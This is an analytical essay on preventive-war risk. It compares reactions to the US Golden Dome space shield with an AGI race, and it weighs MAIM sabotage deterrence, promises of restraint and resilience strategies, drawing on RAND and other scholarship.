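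The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space and to uphold "global strategic stability with concrete actions", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). The military analyst Song Zhongping told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that other countries "may be forced to respond". In an earlier analysis, Xinhua, the state news agency, had warned of a "security dilemma", in which other countries strengthen their anti-satellite weapons and the United States then treats those weapons as a new threat. The foreign ministry later published a position paper opposing weapons in space, according to the news site Minval Politika.

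Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 16 September that Moscow was checking the American claim. According to TASS's *Russia double-checks situation following US statements about weapons in space* (2026), he also called for a ban on all weapons in orbit and denied any plan to put nuclear weapons there. The ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, spoke of "colossal" risks, according to the Greek site Insider.gr, and announced draft resolutions at the United Nations.

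Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian arms control official, told the General Assembly in October that Golden Dome would soon put strike weapons in orbit and make it possible to use or threaten force in space, from space and against objects in space, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). "Soon" is probably an exaggeration, since flight tests are not due to start until 2027.

The responses documented here are protests, a position paper and draft resolutions, none of which announces an attack on the shield or describes a step towards one. Song's warning about a forced response could mean anything from more missiles to anti-satellite weapons. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* mentions a Congressional Research Service report of 4 November in which how Russia and China might respond is still an open question.

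Public statements are a poor guide to secret preparations. The details of Soviet plans to attack an SDI shield, for example, came out only after the Cold War.

The United States suspects Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, where it could disable many interceptors at once. Russia denies this. American officials made the suspicion public in February 2024, almost a year before Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield, so even proof that the weapon exists would not by itself show that Russia was preparing to attack the shield.

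Anti-satellite tests would be as ambiguous as those of the Soviet Naryad-V. Stronger evidence of an intended attack would be a plan timed to the launch of the interceptors, or quiet questions to other governments about how they would react. Even those can be part of a bluff, as Soviet behaviour towards China in 1969 probably was.

### Why AI belongs in the same argument

RAND's exercises dealt with AGI, or broadly human-level AI, which might be followed by superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists two fears for nuclear deterrence: that a superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles so that its owner could destroy them, and that it might design an impenetrable missile defence. Either would create a disarming capability, and a rival could see a window closing, much as with Golden Dome.

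A rival can count missile-defence satellites, but it can't easily see what the other side's AI systems can do. The computers that run those systems also serve civilian purposes, so there may be no visible moment when a project becomes a threat.

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND built a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive attack and applied it to three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find an attack more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

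Several variables from the bargaining models could produce this result. One is the damage each state would suffer in a war. A state that already has AGI may have new ways to limit that damage, while a state trying to stop a monopoly would have to fight without them. Another is certainty, since the state with AGI knows what its own system can do and the other has to rely on a forecast. The balance of forces also matters, because it is easier to attack a project that is behind than one that is about to succeed. The state with the monopoly is like a shield builder whose rival is about to recover, and the state trying to stop the monopoly is like that rival.

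A monopoly holder might have to attack again each time a competitor rebuilt. It would gain little from any of these attacks if the competitor could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Fearon's case for doubt

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appears earlier, doubts that AI will take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence.

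He gives three reasons: the tasks are extremely complex, nobody can test them realistically, and the defender has many ways to respond. The defender can use decoys and move its forces at random, so that even a perfect record of their past movements doesn't predict the next one. It can also keep its command computers off any network an attacker might break into, and deliver weapons by means other than missiles.

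A lack of testing would make it hard for an attacker to be confident of destroying a whole arsenal. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of 300 weapons, it would need about a 99.96 percent chance of destroying each one, if the attempts are independent. To be 95 percent sure of being that reliable, it would need about 8,500 successful trials in a row. Simulations could replace trials only if the attacker trusted them to include whatever the defender had kept secret.

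An AI might find a shortcut, such as a single flaw in the command system that would let an attacker disable every weapon at once. But the attacker would be risking its cities on a flaw that it could not test without revealing it, and that the defender might already have repaired.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. A defender with its own superintelligence, or even just a good AI, could be equally inventive at hiding its weapons. Sceptics including Fearon also point out that new inventions have to go through procurement and production. Even if an AI designed an orbital defence in a week, deploying it would still take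 years of rocket launches, which other governments would see.

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, raises a different objection in the same collection, distinguishing what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Leaders who believe the other side is close to being able to carry out a disarming strike could launch a preventive attack, even if such a strike is a fantasy. Miles Brundage, another contributor, also warns that a state with this belief may feel an "imperative to strike first".

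This makes Fearon's argument less reassuring for governments, but doesn't refute it, because his argument is about capabilities. Brundage's phrase still needs some caution, because the weaker side gains so little by starting a nuclear war that the belief is more likely to lead to sabotage, or to nervous decisions in a crisis.

### A standing threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of sabotage as a form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to gain a monopoly on artificial superintelligence (ASI), its rivals will disable the project, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds strikes on the energy supply for training to the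 possible forms of sabotage.

In terms of the bargaining models, MAIM is a threat of limited preventive attack, made in advance so that nobody has to carry it out. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes nearly all the claims MAIM rests on.

The proposal assumes that states will see a rival's project as a threat to their survival. Mazarr replies that so far neither the United States nor China seems to think this way. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, argues that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That assumption is sensible for planning, but it is weaker evidence than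 reports of what Chinese experts think.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also consider sabotage relatively easy. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. These claims are partly about different kinds of attack. A cyberattack that quietly spoils one training run may well be feasible, while destroying a country's whole capacity to build AI would mean a major war. But spoiling one run gains little time, so the attacker would have to succeed repeatedly against a target that learned from each attempt.

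Deterrence also requires a threshold that everyone can recognise. Mazarr sees no obvious point in AI progress at which to attack, and doubts that intelligence would be good enough to justify a war. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a rival is making a real bid for monopoly, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of such bids but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. About three in four alarms would be false. The superpowers had far better information about missiles, from satellites and spies, and still made large mistakes.

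The threat of attack might even speed up the race to superintelligence. Mazarr points out that a state that gets there before anyone attacks may be able to prevent the attack, so it has a reason to hurry. Spaniel's argument about Stalin's bomb follows the same logic.

His most important objection is that Cold War deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike before the other has attacked anyone. Mazarr and his colleagues fear this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

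Defenders of MAIM dispute that the threat is aggressive. When Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called it "unilateral and coercive", an article in AI Frontiers replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. The article adds that pursuing such dominance can be considered an act of war. It concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicts that norms will adapt. General Anderson made almost the same argument when he redefined aggression in the 1940s. Both arguments depend on knowing what the other side intends to do with what it is building, and a government that expects to be attacked for building it will hide as much as it can.

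### How fast, and who stays in control

Mazarr himself thinks the dangerous moment may never come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and to take years to produce practical advantages. No single step would let one country dominate the others. If he is right, the bargaining models would also predict peace, because small shifts in power are easier to compensate for.

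Gradual progress in AI could still cause an abrupt loss of deterrence, just as steady construction of interceptors could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also takes seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to the paper, states would be especially willing to risk nuclear war if they could see one happening in a rival's laboratories.

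The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage has the more usual worry, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Each may be right about a different cause of war. A long, unclear transition worsens the problem of private information by giving both sides time to form mistaken beliefs, while a fast one worsens the commitment problem because the side that is ahead has too little time to compensate the other. Openness would help in either case, but a government in a race might not offer it.

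The three dangers in the title of the triple-risk paper are losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. The paper gives fairly strong reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over harmless-looking work in data centres. Some also expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

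But the paper also describes ways a race could make war more likely without anyone choosing a preventive attack. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. One side may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already damaged its forces. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting. These are arguments about what might happen, but most depend only on familiar problems becoming faster and more opaque, and don't require AI to defeat nuclear deterrence.

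The risk of losing control of AI has no close equivalent in missile defence. A rival of the United States might attack an AI project because it expects the Americans to use the result against it or to lose control of it. A promise not to exploit superiority addresses only the first fear, since the project could be catastrophic even if everyone involved meant well. To reduce the second fear, the leading state would have to show that its safety measures work. The paper recommends that the United States give priority to AI safety, alone and with others, and says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

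### Three ways to avert a preventive strike

Mueller sorts the possible remedies by how they influence a government that is considering an attack. They can lead the government to expect that the attack will fail, that its own losses will be too great, or that waiting will turn out better than it feared.

He calls the first approach denial. The state with the AI project hardens its buildings, hides them and keeps spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. Punishment means threatening retaliation, which works well against an open missile strike but poorly against deniable sabotage. If a state would inflict damage of 60 in return but has only a one in four chance of proving who was responsible, the expected punishment is 15. Positive inducements, such as openness or shared technology, make the status quo more attractive than attacking. Reagan's offer to share SDI was an inducement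 of this kind, and Gorbachev's answer shows how easily such offers can fail.

Secrecy, threats of retaliation and inducements would all apply to an orbital shield, but they can interfere with one another. Hiding the project makes it harder to attack, but also makes it harder to convince others that it is harmless. Threatening retaliation may discourage sabotage while confirming the rival's view of the builder's intentions. Only inducements change what the rival expects from peace, and in the bargaining models the main motive for preventive nuclear war was the expectation of a terrible peace.

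### Restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, develops this last approach by looking for ways the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" adversaries. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have written that states cannot trust their rivals on this point. Patell and Guest object that this argument leaves out how a state might deliberately build such trust.

A promise has two weaknesses. The first, which the paper calls the power-shift problem, is that penalties that matter to a state today may not matter once it is far stronger. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive state, and that breaking a public promise would damage its reputation by 20. It would make the promise anyway, wait until it was strong enough and then break it, so its rivals learn nothing about its intentions from the promise. Rapid economic growth could shrink the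 penalty further, because sums that are large now might look trivial later.

The other difficulty, which the paper calls the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it.

Public promises would also be harder to enforce than usual. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seems to gain from it. Other governments can normally hold a state to its word because they will deal with it again, but they have less leverage over a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

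The paper therefore distinguishes costly signals, which convey information or change a state's incentives, from foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Its less speculative measures include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into specifications for AI behaviour, hardware mechanisms to avoid AI with certain capabilities, and rules on personnel, internal use and war powers. The more speculative ones include escrow arrangements, "active shields" and automatic degradation, and some would need technology that doesn't exist.

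Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent war, because an adversary may already doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would then use it to subjugate others. In one of the earlier examples, leaders who dreaded subjugation fought if they put its chance above about 27 percent. If they think each of these three steps is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of subjugation is 34 percent and they fight. Measures that lowered only the probability of the last step, to 50 percent, would reduce the overall chance to about 25 percent, and they would wait.

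Restraint measures also need not be permanent. If adversaries expect to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, they need protection only until then.

This is the most direct attempt to solve the commitment problem, since it concerns what the stronger side will do later. It is hard to verify, however. A rival can read a published doctrine or law but can't be sure that future leaders will obey it. The rival can also read a published specification, but the military might secretly run a different version. Inspectors might be able to examine hardware, though this would reveal how the most sensitive computers work.

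Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the 2025 collection that this makes traditional arms control a poor fit for AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Observers could then more easily tell whether a state's system was military or civilian, but not how the state intended to use it.

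### Resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) ask how a state could get through the transition without having to trust anyone. Drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare counters to an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

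Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also centres on resilience. He would disperse and harden AI infrastructure and protect society more widely, for example through better cybersecurity and disaster recovery. He also proposes better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress.

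Resilience leaves the commitment problem unsolved but makes less depend on it. If a rival's submarines and command systems would survive anything that an AI-equipped opponent could attempt, the shift in power is smaller and the opponent's promises matter less. Whether this reassures anyone depends on who becomes more resilient:

| Measure | Effect on the commitment problem | What the rival could check |
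|---|---|---|
| Leading state promises restraint | Makes a future betrayal more costly | The wording, but not whether leaders will keep to it |
| Leading state gives up a capability | Removes the means of betrayal | The hardware, if inspectors get enough access |
| Rival protects its own retaliation | Reduces what a betrayal could achieve | Its own forces, which it can test and exercise |
| Leading state protects its AI project | None directly, but sabotage gains less | Very little, if the protection relies on secrecy |

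The rival can take the third measure without anyone's permission, and it knows better than anyone else how well the measure is working. It still can't test its forces against an AI it has never seen, but the leading state can't test its AI against those forces either, and an attacker has to be much more confident than a defender. The leading state could help by not trying to undo this protection, although a government that builds a shield may not want its rival's warheads to become harder to stop.

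American proposals stress the last measure, which has a mixed effect. A well-protected project gives a rival less reason to attempt sabotage and American leaders less reason to panic about it. But the rival also loses its main way of slowing the project without a war, so it may want to act before the protection is in place. Concealment makes this worse, because a government can't easily hide its data centres and also reassure others about what happens inside them. This makes concealment hard to reconcile with the transparency about American posture that Mazarr also wants.

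Frelinger and Mueller's counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces raise the same difficulty. Some could be missile defences, and China would have to judge whether the United States had built them to survive an attack or to protect itself from retaliation after launching one.
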